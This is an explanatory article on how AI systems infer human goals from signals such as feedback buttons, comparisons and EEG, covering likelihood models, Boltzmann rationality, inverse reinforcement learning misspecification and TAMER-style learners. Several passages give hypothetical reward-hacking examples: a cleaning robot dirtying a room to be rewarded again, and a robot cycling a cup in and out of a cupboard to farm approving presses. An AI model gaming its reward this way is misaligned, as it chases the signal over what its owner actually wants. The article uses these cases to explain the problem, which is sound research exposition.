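# Learning human goals from different information sources, from feedback buttons to EEG

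## What an information source is, and the range from buttons to brain signals

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what an observer can see or measure about them. An AI system has to do this whenever it must serve someone's goals that nobody has programmed into it. A new household robot, for example, has no record of where its owners keep their cups or which papers on the table are important to them. It has to learn these things from sources such as a press of a thumbs-up button, a choice between two options, a demonstration, a sentence, a frown, or the brain's electrical activity, which electroencephalography (EEG) measures with electrodes on the scalp.

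Writing a machine's goals down in advance often does not work. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, a survey of machines that learn from people what those people would like them to do, gives several reasons. One product goes to many users with different preferences, and its designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. Even a known task in a known setting can be hard to express as a reward function, which represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome or action. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, mention a cleaning robot whose owner wants a clean room but whose reward function rewards the act of cleaning. After cleaning the room, the robot dirties it on purpose so that it can collect the reward for cleaning it again.

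### Goals, sources and interpretations

A goal is anything a person would like the machine to do or bring about. It may be as small as having one cup in one cupboard, and the person need not be able to put it into words. An information source is anything observable about a person that a machine uses as evidence of that person's goals. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners...*, group together a teacher's movements, the teacher's gaze while the learner attempts the task, presses of "good" and "bad" buttons, and spoken comments. They argue that each of these gives partial and ambiguous information about what the teacher wants. Although a button press looks like a verdict, the machine therefore has to interpret it, as it does a glance.

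An interpretation is a stated rule for how likely each signal is, given each possible goal. Statisticians call such a rule a likelihood model. For a feedback button, it specifies how likely a person would be to press the button if she had a particular goal. A rule such as "thumbs up means good" goes in the other direction, from the signal to the goal. The advantage of starting from the goal is that the same rule also covers times when she could have pressed the button and did not.

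Many learning programs contain no such rule explicitly, but Cederborg argues that they still rely on one. A program that copies a person's actions makes assumptions about how actions relate to wants, and a program that maximises approving presses minus disapproving ones makes assumptions about what people mean by pressing. Whether those assumptions are mistaken depends on what the machine is for. If a designer only wants a machine that collects approving presses, any trick that collects more of them is a success and there is nothing to misinterpret. If the designer wants a machine that does what the person would like, the same trick is a failure, and two interpretations can be compared by how well they capture what the person wants. Cederborg does not expect anyone to find a perfect interpretation, just as a robot in a forest will never have a perfect model of the forest, but some interpretations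 are much more wrong than others.

### One press, two readings

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns an interpretation into a conclusion about goals. It multiplies the probability that each goal had before the signal by the probability of the signal under that goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

P(goal | signal) = P(signal | goal) × P(goal) / P(signal)

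The vertical bar means "given". P(signal) is the sum of the products for all the goals under consideration, and dividing by this sum rescales them.

Suppose a robot carries the dirty plates from a table to the sink but leaves a pile of papers on the table. Its owner presses a thumbs-up button. The robot's program assigns a 50% probability to her wanting the plates gone and the papers left alone, and 50% to her wanting the whole table clear. The numbers in this example are invented.

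Under one interpretation, people press the button when a result satisfies them. If she wanted the papers left alone, the job is finished, and the probability of a press is 0.8. If she wanted the table clear, the job is only half done, and the probability is 0.4. Multiplying each by the goal's starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The probability of the first goal therefore rises to 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%.

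People might instead press the button to encourage a learner that is making progress, and stop once the job is done. Under this interpretation, the press has a probability of 0.3 if she wanted the papers left alone and 0.6 if she wanted the table clear. Multiplying each by its prior of 0.5 gives 0.15 and 0.30, so the probability of the first goal falls to 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%. After the same press, the robot should leave the papers under the first interpretation but should probably go back for them under the second.

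The result depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The first interpretation makes the press twice as likely under the first goal as under the second, and the other makes it half as likely. After five independent presses on similar occasions, the ratio is 32 to 1 for or against the first goal, which puts that goal at 97% under the first interpretation and 3% under the other. The extra presses make the program more confident in its conclusion under either interpretation, but they don't show which conclusion is right.

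If the owner had not pressed the button, that would also have been evidence about the goal. Under the first interpretation, the probability of not pressing is 0.2 if the goal is to leave the papers alone and 0.6 if it is the other goal, so the probability that the goal is to leave the papers alone would drop to 25%. Under the second interpretation, the probabilities of not pressing are 0.7 and 0.4, so it would rise to 64%.

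### From buttons to brain signals

Any source can take the place of the button in this calculation. Six of them, in rough order from the one that seems easiest to read to the one that seems hardest, are these:

- An evaluative button, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, records that a person marked some behaviour as good or bad, and when.
- A comparison records which of two or more options a person picked.
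- A demonstration records the actions of a person carrying out the task.
- An instruction records the words in which a person asks for something.
- A camera pointed at the face records the movements that make up a facial expression.
- EEG records small changes in voltage at the scalp, which come from the combined activity of a great many brain cells.

Cederborg describes a "full spectrum of information sources", with evaluative buttons at one end and EEG at the other. The order in between is less fixed. Facial expressions are particularly hard to place, because people understand them immediately but machines need a lot of processing to recognise them.

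That mismatch arises because a machine must both recognise a signal (is this a smile?) and interpret it (what does a smile suggest about what she wants?), two jobs that are easy to confuse. Recognising a button press is trivial. As Poole and Lee point out, recognising facial expressions or brain activity takes a classifier, a program trained to sort recordings under labels, and its mistakes add noise to what the learner receives. *Brain-controlled robots* (MIT News) describes a system that uses EEG to detect whether a person has noticed a robot making a mistake. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) try to get more out of EEG by inferring which texts people prefer from recordings made while they simply read, so that language models could be trained without asking anyone for a rating. In both cases, a classifier that never erred would only recognise the signal. Someone would still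 have to say, for example, how likely a noticed mistake is under each goal the person might have.

Researchers often sort sources more coarsely, into explicit and implicit. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) report the usual definitions in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. People give explicit feedback consciously, and a learner can use it directly. Implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or talk not directed at the machine, needs processing first. A third label, multi-modal, covers combinations. Poole and Lee instead reserve "implicit" for social cues that others can observe, and add "intrinsic" for biological signals such as brain activity, heart rate or blood pressure.

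Metz and colleagues find the usual division between explicit and implicit feedback helpful but too broad. From a survey of 141 papers, they derive nine dimensions along which feedback can vary: human intent, expression form, engagement, target relation, content level, target actuality, temporal granularity, choice set size and exclusivity. The usual division covers at most one of these. For example, a thumbs-up and a comparison are both explicit, but they differ in target relation, because a person gives a thumbs-up to one thing by itself and a comparison involves at least two. Temporal granularity separates a button press after every movement from a single rating of a whole evening's work. Choice set size separates a control with two positions from an instruction, where the person could have chosen from countless sentences.

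How to interpret a signal depends on what else the person could have done. A thumbs up from someone whose only alternative was thumbs down may mean no more than "tolerable". If there had also been a button marked "fine, but not like that", the same thumbs up would be stronger evidence of approval.

Metz and colleagues also include a translation step in their formal account. The interaction with the person yields a measurement, and a separate function turns that measurement into feedback that can update the learner's estimate of the reward function. All measurements, including button presses, go through this step. Poole and Lee's "interpretation" step is narrower and covers only whether the learner represents feedback as a number or as a category. Storing a press as +1 doesn't establish whether the owner was satisfied or was cheering the robot on.

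### Skill in use and knowledge of the rules

The nine dimensions don't cover whether the people who produce a signal can explain how they produce it, which matters a great deal to a designer. This question is central to Cederborg's account of the spectrum. Cederborg claims that familiar sources are easy to misread because people are good at using them but poor at describing how they do it, while unfamiliar sources have no default interpretation, so the designer has to build one.

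Cederborg suggests that familiar sources "might be prone" to obvious but incorrect interpretations, for instance where people are good at dealing with a source but "maybe less good at introspecting on" it. The remark comes from a passage defining the scope of a survey, not from an experiment. Determining how well people can report on their own use of a signal requires psychological evidence.

People can have a skill without explicit knowledge of its rules, or the knowledge without the skill. A native English speaker says "a big red bus", never "a red big bus", but usually cannot state the rule, while a foreign student may recite the rule and still get the phrase wrong. The entries below apply this distinction to the six sources. They are rough judgements, not measurements.

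| Source | Skill in use | Explicit knowledge of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative buttons | High | Low, though it feels high |
| Comparisons | High | Low to moderate: people know what they picked, less often what tipped the choice |
| Demonstrations | High for practised tasks | Low: much of a practised movement is habit |
| Instructions | High | Moderate: people can explain words, less easily what they left unsaid |
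| Facial expressions | High | Low |
| EEG | None | None in the person recorded; some among researchers |

No source in the table combines low skill with high explicit knowledge, but a designer can make one. If a panel comes with a printed card ("press twice if the plate was too hot"), everyone can recite its rules, but people will still fumble with it for the first hour. The panel's meaning is clear because somebody defined it. The meaning of a thumbs up comes largely from habits of praising and encouraging that people formed long before they used the machine, even though it looks like a defined code too.

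The wrong interpretation gets into the program because the designer of a button interface is also skilled at using approval, and so finds it obvious that a press means "good". The designer writes that rule into the program. Such a simple rule does little harm between two people, because the listener has the same skill as the speaker and can tell "well done, keep going" from "well done, that's it". The program has only the rule, so it can't tell them apart. A wrong rule doesn't cause an error either. The calculation about the papers on the table ran smoothly under both interpretations and gave a definite answer each time.

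A program can't learn which of two goals a person has from an EEG recording unless someone has specified which recordings are more likely under which goal. Without that interpretation, it can only treat the recording as equally likely under both, so under Bayes' rule two goals that started at 50% stay there. The missing interpretation is impossible to overlook, and in that limited sense an unfamiliar source like EEG is safer than a familiar one.

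The advantage may not last. Cederborg worries that, at the complex end of the spectrum, questions of interpretation get lost among the technical problems of detecting and representing the signal. A team that spends a year training a classifier to label brain activity "error" or "no error" ends up with two labels that look much like a pair of buttons, so it is easy to interpret them in the way that seems obvious for buttons. Poole and Lee hold that brain signals can readily be interpreted as evaluative feedback, meaning a judgement of how good or bad the machine's behaviour was. That may turn out to be a good interpretation, but it is borrowed from another information source. Cederborg warns against doing the same with faces. A machine that maximises smiles minus frowns relies on an assumption that is doubtful even for buttons, and we cannot be certain that people smile according to the same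 rules they follow when pressing buttons.

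## Writing an interpretation down as a formula

In the example of the plates and the papers, somebody had to supply the probability of a button press under each goal. Making up these numbers is easy for one button and two goals. A household robot receives many kinds of signal and has to account for an enormous number of possible goals, so its designers need a formula to calculate the probabilities.

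Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a formula that covers many kinds of signal at once. They treat every signal as a choice that a person makes from a set of options. Each option stands for some behaviour of the robot, and people tend to choose the options whose behaviour suits their goals:

P(signal | goal) = exp(β × R(signal)) / sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all the options

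Here R(option) is the expected reward, under the goal in question, of the behaviour that the option stands for. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 she picks every option equally often, so her signals carry no information about her goal. As β grows, she comes closer to always picking the best one. The notation exp(x) means e raised to the power x, where e is about 2.718. If β × R is 1 higher for one option than for another, she is about 2.718 times as likely to choose the first as the second.

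People who choose in this way are called "Boltzmann-rational". The model is much older than its use in robotics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces a line from McFadden's logit model of choice, published in 1974, to direct preference optimisation, a method of training language models on people's comparisons. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the model. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain distance of the best available reward. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula gives the most random one, which has the highest entropy, and so assumes as little as possible beyond what we know. A larger distance corresponds to a lower β.

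A designer who uses the formula has to fill in three things:

- the choice set, which contains every signal the person could have given;
- the mapping from each signal to the behaviour it stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function;
- the value of β.

For a robot's off switch, the choice set has two options, pressing the switch or leaving it alone. The mapping matches each option to a robot behavior. Pressing the switch stands for what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. A press is evidence that standing still is better than the rest of the robot's plan, and the robot can use that evidence on later occasions too.

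### A comparison, a button and a brain response

A comparison is the easiest source to fit into the formula. The choice set contains the two behaviours, A and B, that the person looked at, and each option stands for itself. The formula then simplifies to

P(A over B | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

so only the difference between the two rewards matters.

For a pair of approval buttons, the choice set is thumbs up and thumbs down. Jeon and colleagues map thumbs up to what the robot did and thumbs down to what the person had expected it to do, because experiments suggest that people judge a robot against their expectations. The probability of a thumbs up then depends on how much better the robot did than the person expected.

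The robot cannot see what she expected, however. Suppose again that it takes away the plates and leaves the papers, and that β is 1. If she wanted the papers left alone, this result is worth 2 to her, and an untouched table or one without its papers is worth 0. If she wanted the whole table clear, the result is worth 1, an untouched table 0 and a clear table 2. These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below. The two goals start at 50% each, and she presses thumbs up:

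| What she expected | P(thumbs up) if she wanted the papers left | P(thumbs up) if she wanted the table clear | Probability, after the press, that she wanted the papers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot clears everything | 0.88 | 0.27 | 77% |
| The robot does nothing | 0.88 | 0.73 | 55% |
| The robot takes only the plates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

Depending on the expectation, the same press under the same formula gives anything from fairly strong evidence to none. None of these expectations makes the press count in favour of clearing the papers, although it did when we assumed that people press to encourage a learner. A designer who thinks people press for that reason has to change the mapping itself. The choice set also leaves out pressing nothing, so a designer who wants to learn from silence has to add it as a third option and decide what behaviour it stands for.

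EEG fits the formula badly. A person watching a robot reach for the wrong cup does not select a brain response from a set of possible ones, so there is no choice set. A change in voltage does not stand for a robot behaviour the way a vote for A stands for A. Without a choice, β has nothing to measure. Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to some information that people reveal unintentionally, such as a row of shoes by the front door, but somebody chose to line up the shoes. They accept that the formula will not suit every kind of feedback.

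Bayes' rule still works for EEG because it needs only the probability of each recording under each goal, whether or not anyone made a choice. Those probabilities must come from measurements of how brains respond. A designer who enters the labels "error" and "no error" into the formula as if they were button presses is again using an interpretation meant for buttons.

### What a 73% preference shows

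Suppose a person compares A with B many times and picks A 73% of the time. Rearranging the formula for comparisons gives

R(A) − R(B) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm comes to 0.99, so the difference in reward is about 1 if β is 1, and about 2 if β is 0.5. A fairly careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one produce the same 73%. More comparisons between A and B will pin down the 73% more precisely, but they only ever reveal the product of β and the difference.

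For many purposes this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best option the best. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually from whole sequences of actions. A learner that assumes the wrong β, but is right about everything else, still ranks all possible courses of action correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly explains that a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes looks like one whose rewards are all scaled by the same factor.

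The same factor has to apply everywhere, though. If the owner chooses carefully in the morning (β = 1) and carelessly at night (β = 0.5), a 73% preference reflects a difference of 1 for a choice about breakfast and 2 for a choice about the evening. A robot that uses a single β will treat the two preferences as equally important when it has time to satisfy only one. Similar trouble arises when a program combines buttons with demonstrations, or weighs a person's preference against time or money.

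Assuming that people always choose the best option would remove β, but it would also discard useful information. Because the choices are inconsistent, the 73% rate shows how strong the preference is. A learner that assumed perfect choice could explain the other 27% only by treating A and B as equally good. Skalse and Abate also found that this assumption, unlike the Boltzmann formula, tolerates no error.

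### The same behaviour from opposite goals

The calculation above allowed β to be large or small but assumed it was positive. If β is −1, the person tends to pick whatever is worse for her, and the 73% means that B is better than A by about 1. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, which stays the same when both change sign, so the data fit this reading exactly as well as the original one.

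Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R and a "planner" that turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. The observer sees the actions but never the reward function or the planner. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

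Suppose someone puts her cup in the same cupboard every night. She may want the cup there and act rationally, or she may want it anywhere else and be perfectly anti-rational, always doing what serves her wishes worst. "Rational with reward R" and "anti-rational with reward minus R" predict the same action in every situation, so under Bayes' rule, watching her never changes the odds between them. But a robot meant to help her should do opposite things in the two cases.

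Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because we can always imagine a planner that turns that reward into those actions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore regard the problem as worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can partly resolve by watching a rational person in enough different environments. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit. Suppose two possible worlds would leave exactly the same record of someone's behaviour, but she would prefer different actions in each. A program given only the record must produce the same answers, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however long the record is.

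Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not help rule out the anti-rational woman, though most people would dismiss her as far-fetched. Scientists routinely use this preference to reject strange hypotheses, and a program can apply the same preference by giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a couple of minus signs to a program for a planner and a reward function produces the anti-rational version. The two programs are almost the same length, so preferring the shorter one hardly helps to choose between them.

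A preference for simplicity also favours some useless explanations. In one, the person wants nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she greedily collects it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these two add only a few lines of code to a description of it, so they are close to the shortest possible.

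A believable explanation probably needs to be longer, because it has to describe her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of the planner would have to include details like these, beyond a list of the purchases.

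This last step is weaker than the rest, since Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. They reply that no reasonable language would be like that, though there is no settled definition of "reasonable". The argument about minus signs makes a much weaker assumption, that reversing a sign adds little code.

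Useless explanations also occur in ordinary statistical work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function fits any observed behaviour perfectly, but it may give wrong predictions when circumstances change, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a program has found the person's goal.

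### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn what people want. They argue that assuming everyone is Boltzmann-rational is too strong and assuming only that the explanation is simple is too weak, but that many other assumptions lie between these two. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since human observers can't work these out from behaviour alone either, they must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, will let a machine work out the rest.

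Even very mild assumptions can be useful. If people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, β is positive, which rules out the anti-rational explanation of the 73%. Skalse and Abate show that a similar assumption can let a learner using the Boltzmann formula find the best course of action, even if the formula is wrong about how often people make each mistake. The learner may still rank the other courses of action incorrectly. For this result to hold, people must take every action at least occasionally and, in each situation, take the best action more often than any other. The learner must also be right about how people value the future and about the effects of their actions.

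People do not always meet this condition. Someone who regularly eats the cake she is trying to give up takes the worse action most often, and a program that relies on it will infer that she wants the cake. The designer then needs a more specific account of what goes wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses one such account, rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of paying attention against the effort. An analyst who observes someone in several environments with different rewards can derive inequalities that her preferences and the effort that attention takes her must satisfy together. The result is a range of possible goals.

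*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports proofs that an observer who knows the rule by which people choose can identify rewards, up to a constant, by watching someone in two sufficiently different environments. Watching experts who plan over different lengths of time also helps. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that in a single environment, without further restrictions, many reward functions remain compatible with an expert's behaviour even when the choice rule is known, however much data the observer collects.

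One could also ask people what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists "direct, reliable preference declarations" among the things that can distinguish two otherwise identical worlds. But a statement about one's wishes is another signal, and calling it reliable is an assumption about the person who makes it. A designer therefore has to defend assumptions like this one, or the assumption that β is positive, with something other than a good fit to the behaviour, though none of this makes a positive β doubtful.

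### The cost of a wrong formula

Any formula for human behaviour will be wrong somewhere. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that researchers can already detect differences between real human data and data from the standard formulas. A slightly wrong interpretation might lead to a slightly wrong goal, which a designer could accept, or to a completely wrong one.

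Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this with simulated people in *Human irrationality* (2021). Their program inferred rewards from several kinds of irrational behaviour, using either a correct model of the irrationality or the assumption that everyone was Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption made the inferences worse by far more than any change in the kind of irrationality did. In one example, a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a bigger one is out of sight. The program is built on the assumption that she knew about both, so it infers that the nearby one cannot be much worse.

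Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a guarantee that better models of people lead to better inferences. They first found a bad case, which arises when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any model and any set of observations, they can construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as they like, but whose goal the program gets badly wrong. Her only peculiarity is that some goals make her unusually likely to take exactly the actions the program happened to observe. Hong and colleagues think it unlikely that real people have such biases.

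They can rule out these cases under two conditions. First, a single reward function must fit the person's behaviour best, with no ties. Second, the probability of each action must be "strongly log-concave" in the numbers that define the reward function, called its parameters. Roughly, this means that as a parameter rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make her more likely to choose vanilla. Under these conditions, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most proportional to the average divergence between the model and the person, so halving the divergence halves this upper limit. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that breaks the log-concavity condition.

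Their experiments included Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They recorded 10 people playing it and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A second program then had to infer where the pad was, and its error shrank as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the imitation. This is encouraging, but the goal was a single number, and the researchers improved the model by moving it straight towards the right answer, which researchers don't know when they refine a model of real people.

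Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward can move a reward function a long way without changing what the person wants, while two reward functions with very small values and opposite signs are close together but represent opposite goals. Their own measure is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same way. A mistake about β adds no error by this measure, whereas Hong and colleagues would count it as an error.

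Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake about the discount rate can be disastrous. The discount rate describes how much a person cares about the future. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. For example, a reward function might include a bonus of 900 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a rate of 0.9, the penalty counts for 900 and cancels the bonus, so a person with this reward function would behave just like someone without the bonus and penalty. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.9 therefore can't tell the two reward functions apart from behavior. If the owner's rate is really 0.91, the penalty counts for 910, and each visit to the kitchen has a net reward of −10. A robot that adopted this reward function and planned at her real rate would avoid the kitchen, even if she mildly preferred to send it there. With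 larger bonuses and penalties, even smaller mistakes about the rate would have the same effect.

Mistakes about the effects of actions can do the same damage. A reward function may contain a huge bonus for one outcome and a huge penalty for another, which cancel out at the odds the learner assumes but not at slightly different odds.

A third result in the same paper is that no continuous formula, including the Boltzmann one, can guarantee a good inference if the observed behaviour is off by any amount. Suppose one person barely prefers A and picks it 50.1% of the time, while another barely prefers B and picks A 49.9% of the time. A small error in the observed behaviour is enough to mistake one person for the other, and Skalse and Abate's measure counts that as the largest possible mistake because their goals are opposite. But the mistake may not matter much to the person concerned, because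 she hardly cares which option she gets.

The kitchen example is more serious, and it shows where the two groups disagree. Hong and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the discount rate lead to small errors, but they assume there are no ties, which excludes reward functions like the one with the kitchen bonus. Skalse and Abate allow all reward functions and consider the worst case. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might help, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

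Two results from 2026 do limit how large the reward functions' parameters can be, and their conclusions are milder. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers learning from comparisons when the learner has an imperfect picture of the situation. With suitable settings, the resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error in that picture, so cutting the error to a quarter halves the bias. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the task. Given enough data, the learned reward function works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's own mistaken one. This applies only if some reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, which a strong bias could prevent.

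The results about discount rates and the effects of actions apply to people who plan several steps ahead. Someone who compares two finished tables, or approves of one, doesn't need to plan, so mistakes about discount rates and effects may not arise. The choice set and the mapping can still be wrong. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which a wrong choice set was sometimes catastrophic. With a button, the mapping depends on what the person expected and why she pressed it, and we can learn that only by studying people who press buttons.

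## Evaluative buttons: what a press means

When a household robot puts a cup away and its owner presses "good", the press may be a reward, a judgment of what the robot just did, a sign that it did better than usual, or an instruction about how to act from now on. Researchers have built learning programs around each of these readings. The same presses lead these programs to behave differently, and experiments on human teachers give some idea of which reading fits how people press.

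The following example applies to all four. A robot picks up a cup from the table, carries it to the cupboard and puts it inside, and its owner presses +1 after each move. If the robot then takes the cup out and returns it to the table, she presses −1. When the robot stands still, she presses nothing. The numbers in this example and the worked examples below are invented.

### A reward to be maximised

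Reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much reward as it can over time, so the simplest way to use a button is to count each press as a reward. Suppose the program has a discount rate of 0.95 per move. Putting the cup away and stopping there is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85

Taking the cup out again costs 0.95³, or 0.86, which brings the total down to about 2.00. But the cup is now back on the table, and the robot can earn the three approving presses again. If it goes round this four-move circuit forever, the total is

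2.00 + 0.95⁴ × 2.00 + 0.95⁸ × 2.00 + … = 10.8

So the robot never leaves the cup in the cupboard, even though each press made sense as teaching. The program doesn't have to be very far-sighted for this to happen, because circling earns more discounted reward than stopping at any discount rate above about 0.54.

Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe two ways for a teacher to remove one. She can punish the backward step more heavily. Here the press for taking the cup out would have to be below −2.7, because putting the cup away again earns 0.95 × 2.85. Or she can reward the intermediate steps less. If she rewards only the last move, taking the cup out earns −1 immediately and a reward three moves later that is worth only 0.86 after discounting, so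 the robot leaves the cup where it is. But a robot that doesn't yet know the task then gets no reward until it happens to finish.

Both remedies require the owner to think like someone designing incentives, which gets harder as the task gets longer. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that she would have to watch for every possible detour and set a punishment for each. They also describe what happens when the teacher leaves. A program that tidies only to collect presses has no reason to tidy once the presses stop, whereas a toddler whose mother encouraged her to keep trying to open a box may carry on after her mother leaves the room.

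Treating presses as rewards has sometimes worked, for example in training the controller of a prosthetic arm. A press can be a reward if the person giving it designed it as one, but treating it as a reward causes problems when the person means something else by it.

### A judgement of the last action

Knox and Stone's TAMER algorithm, published in 2009, treats a press as a judgment of what the learner has just done. The learner learns to predict how the person will respond to each action in each situation, then takes the action with the best predicted response. It does not add in the responses it expects to later actions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as setting the discount rate to 0.

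In the cup example, TAMER stops where the owner wants it to. Once the cup is in the cupboard, the predicted response is −1 for taking it out and 0 for standing still, so the robot stands still. The three approving presses it could earn later do not affect the decision. A later version, VI-TAMER, uses a discount rate close to 1 and maximizes the total of predicted presses. With the presses in our example, it would go back to circling.

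A program that looks only one step ahead can still carry out a long task if the person's feedback accounts for later consequences. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) states that TAMER's central assumption is that people already consider the long term when they give feedback. If an owner approves of a move because it looks neat, without noticing that it leaves the robot boxed in behind a chair, the robot will learn to get stuck.

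Timing is another difficulty. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and a fast robot makes many decisions in that time, so TAMER divides each press among several recent actions according to how likely the person was to have meant each one. *Deep TAMER* (2017) combined this method with a neural network to learn the Atari game Bowling from screen images. The average score of nine policies, each trained by a different person, passed the trainers' own average after 7 minutes of training and an expert player's after 15. The trainers were evidently better at judging throws than at making them. The original TAMER, which uses a much simpler model of the person's responses, did poorly on the same task.

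TAMER's weakness is its assumption that the same action will get the same response every time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) constructed a case where this assumption fails. They wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first trained it to stay near the ball by giving a burst of rapid presses, which TAMER adds together into one large response. Then they trained it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove off.

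Suppose the burst gave staying a value of 6 and the later training gave driving a value of 4. A single press adds a new example with a value of 1, and the average for staying drops to 3.5, which is less than 4. The trainer meant "yes, still right", but the press made the program sharply lower its estimate of staying's value. Anyone who praises a new skill lavishly and an old one briefly will have this problem.

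### A comparison with what the learner usually does

Teachers praise new skills more than old ones, and several earlier studies had found that they give less feedback as training goes on. Because the teachers might have been getting tired, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether teachers would praise or punish the same action depending on what the learner had done before.

Online participants were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without walking on green ones. Each participant heard that their dog was starting out "good", "alright" or "bad" at the task, and saw examples of all three kinds of behaviour. Good dogs took the shortest permitted route, alright dogs avoided the green squares but took a detour, and bad dogs walked straight across them. After every step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock at −50, through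 doing nothing at 0, to praise and treats at 50. The dogs didn't learn from this feedback. Each behaved in its usual way for two rounds, and all of them took the detour in the third.

The researchers looked at the response to the first step of that third round, which was the same step for everyone:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
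| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a dog for taking the detour if it used to trample the green squares, and to punish the other dogs for taking it. A program that assumes feedback depends only on the action will treat these responses as contradictory. This is also why Jeon and colleagues' formula for approval buttons, discussed earlier, compares what the robot did with what the person had expected.

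MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback approximates a quantity called the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage is positive if the action is better than the learner's usual behaviour and negative if it is worse.

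Suppose leaving a cup on the table is worth 0, putting it on the kitchen counter 5, and putting it in the cupboard 10. If the robot nearly always leaves cups on the table, moving one to the counter has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always uses the cupboard, the same move has an advantage of −5. Using the cupboard then has an advantage close to 0 because it is what the robot normally does, so the owner can stop pressing the button.

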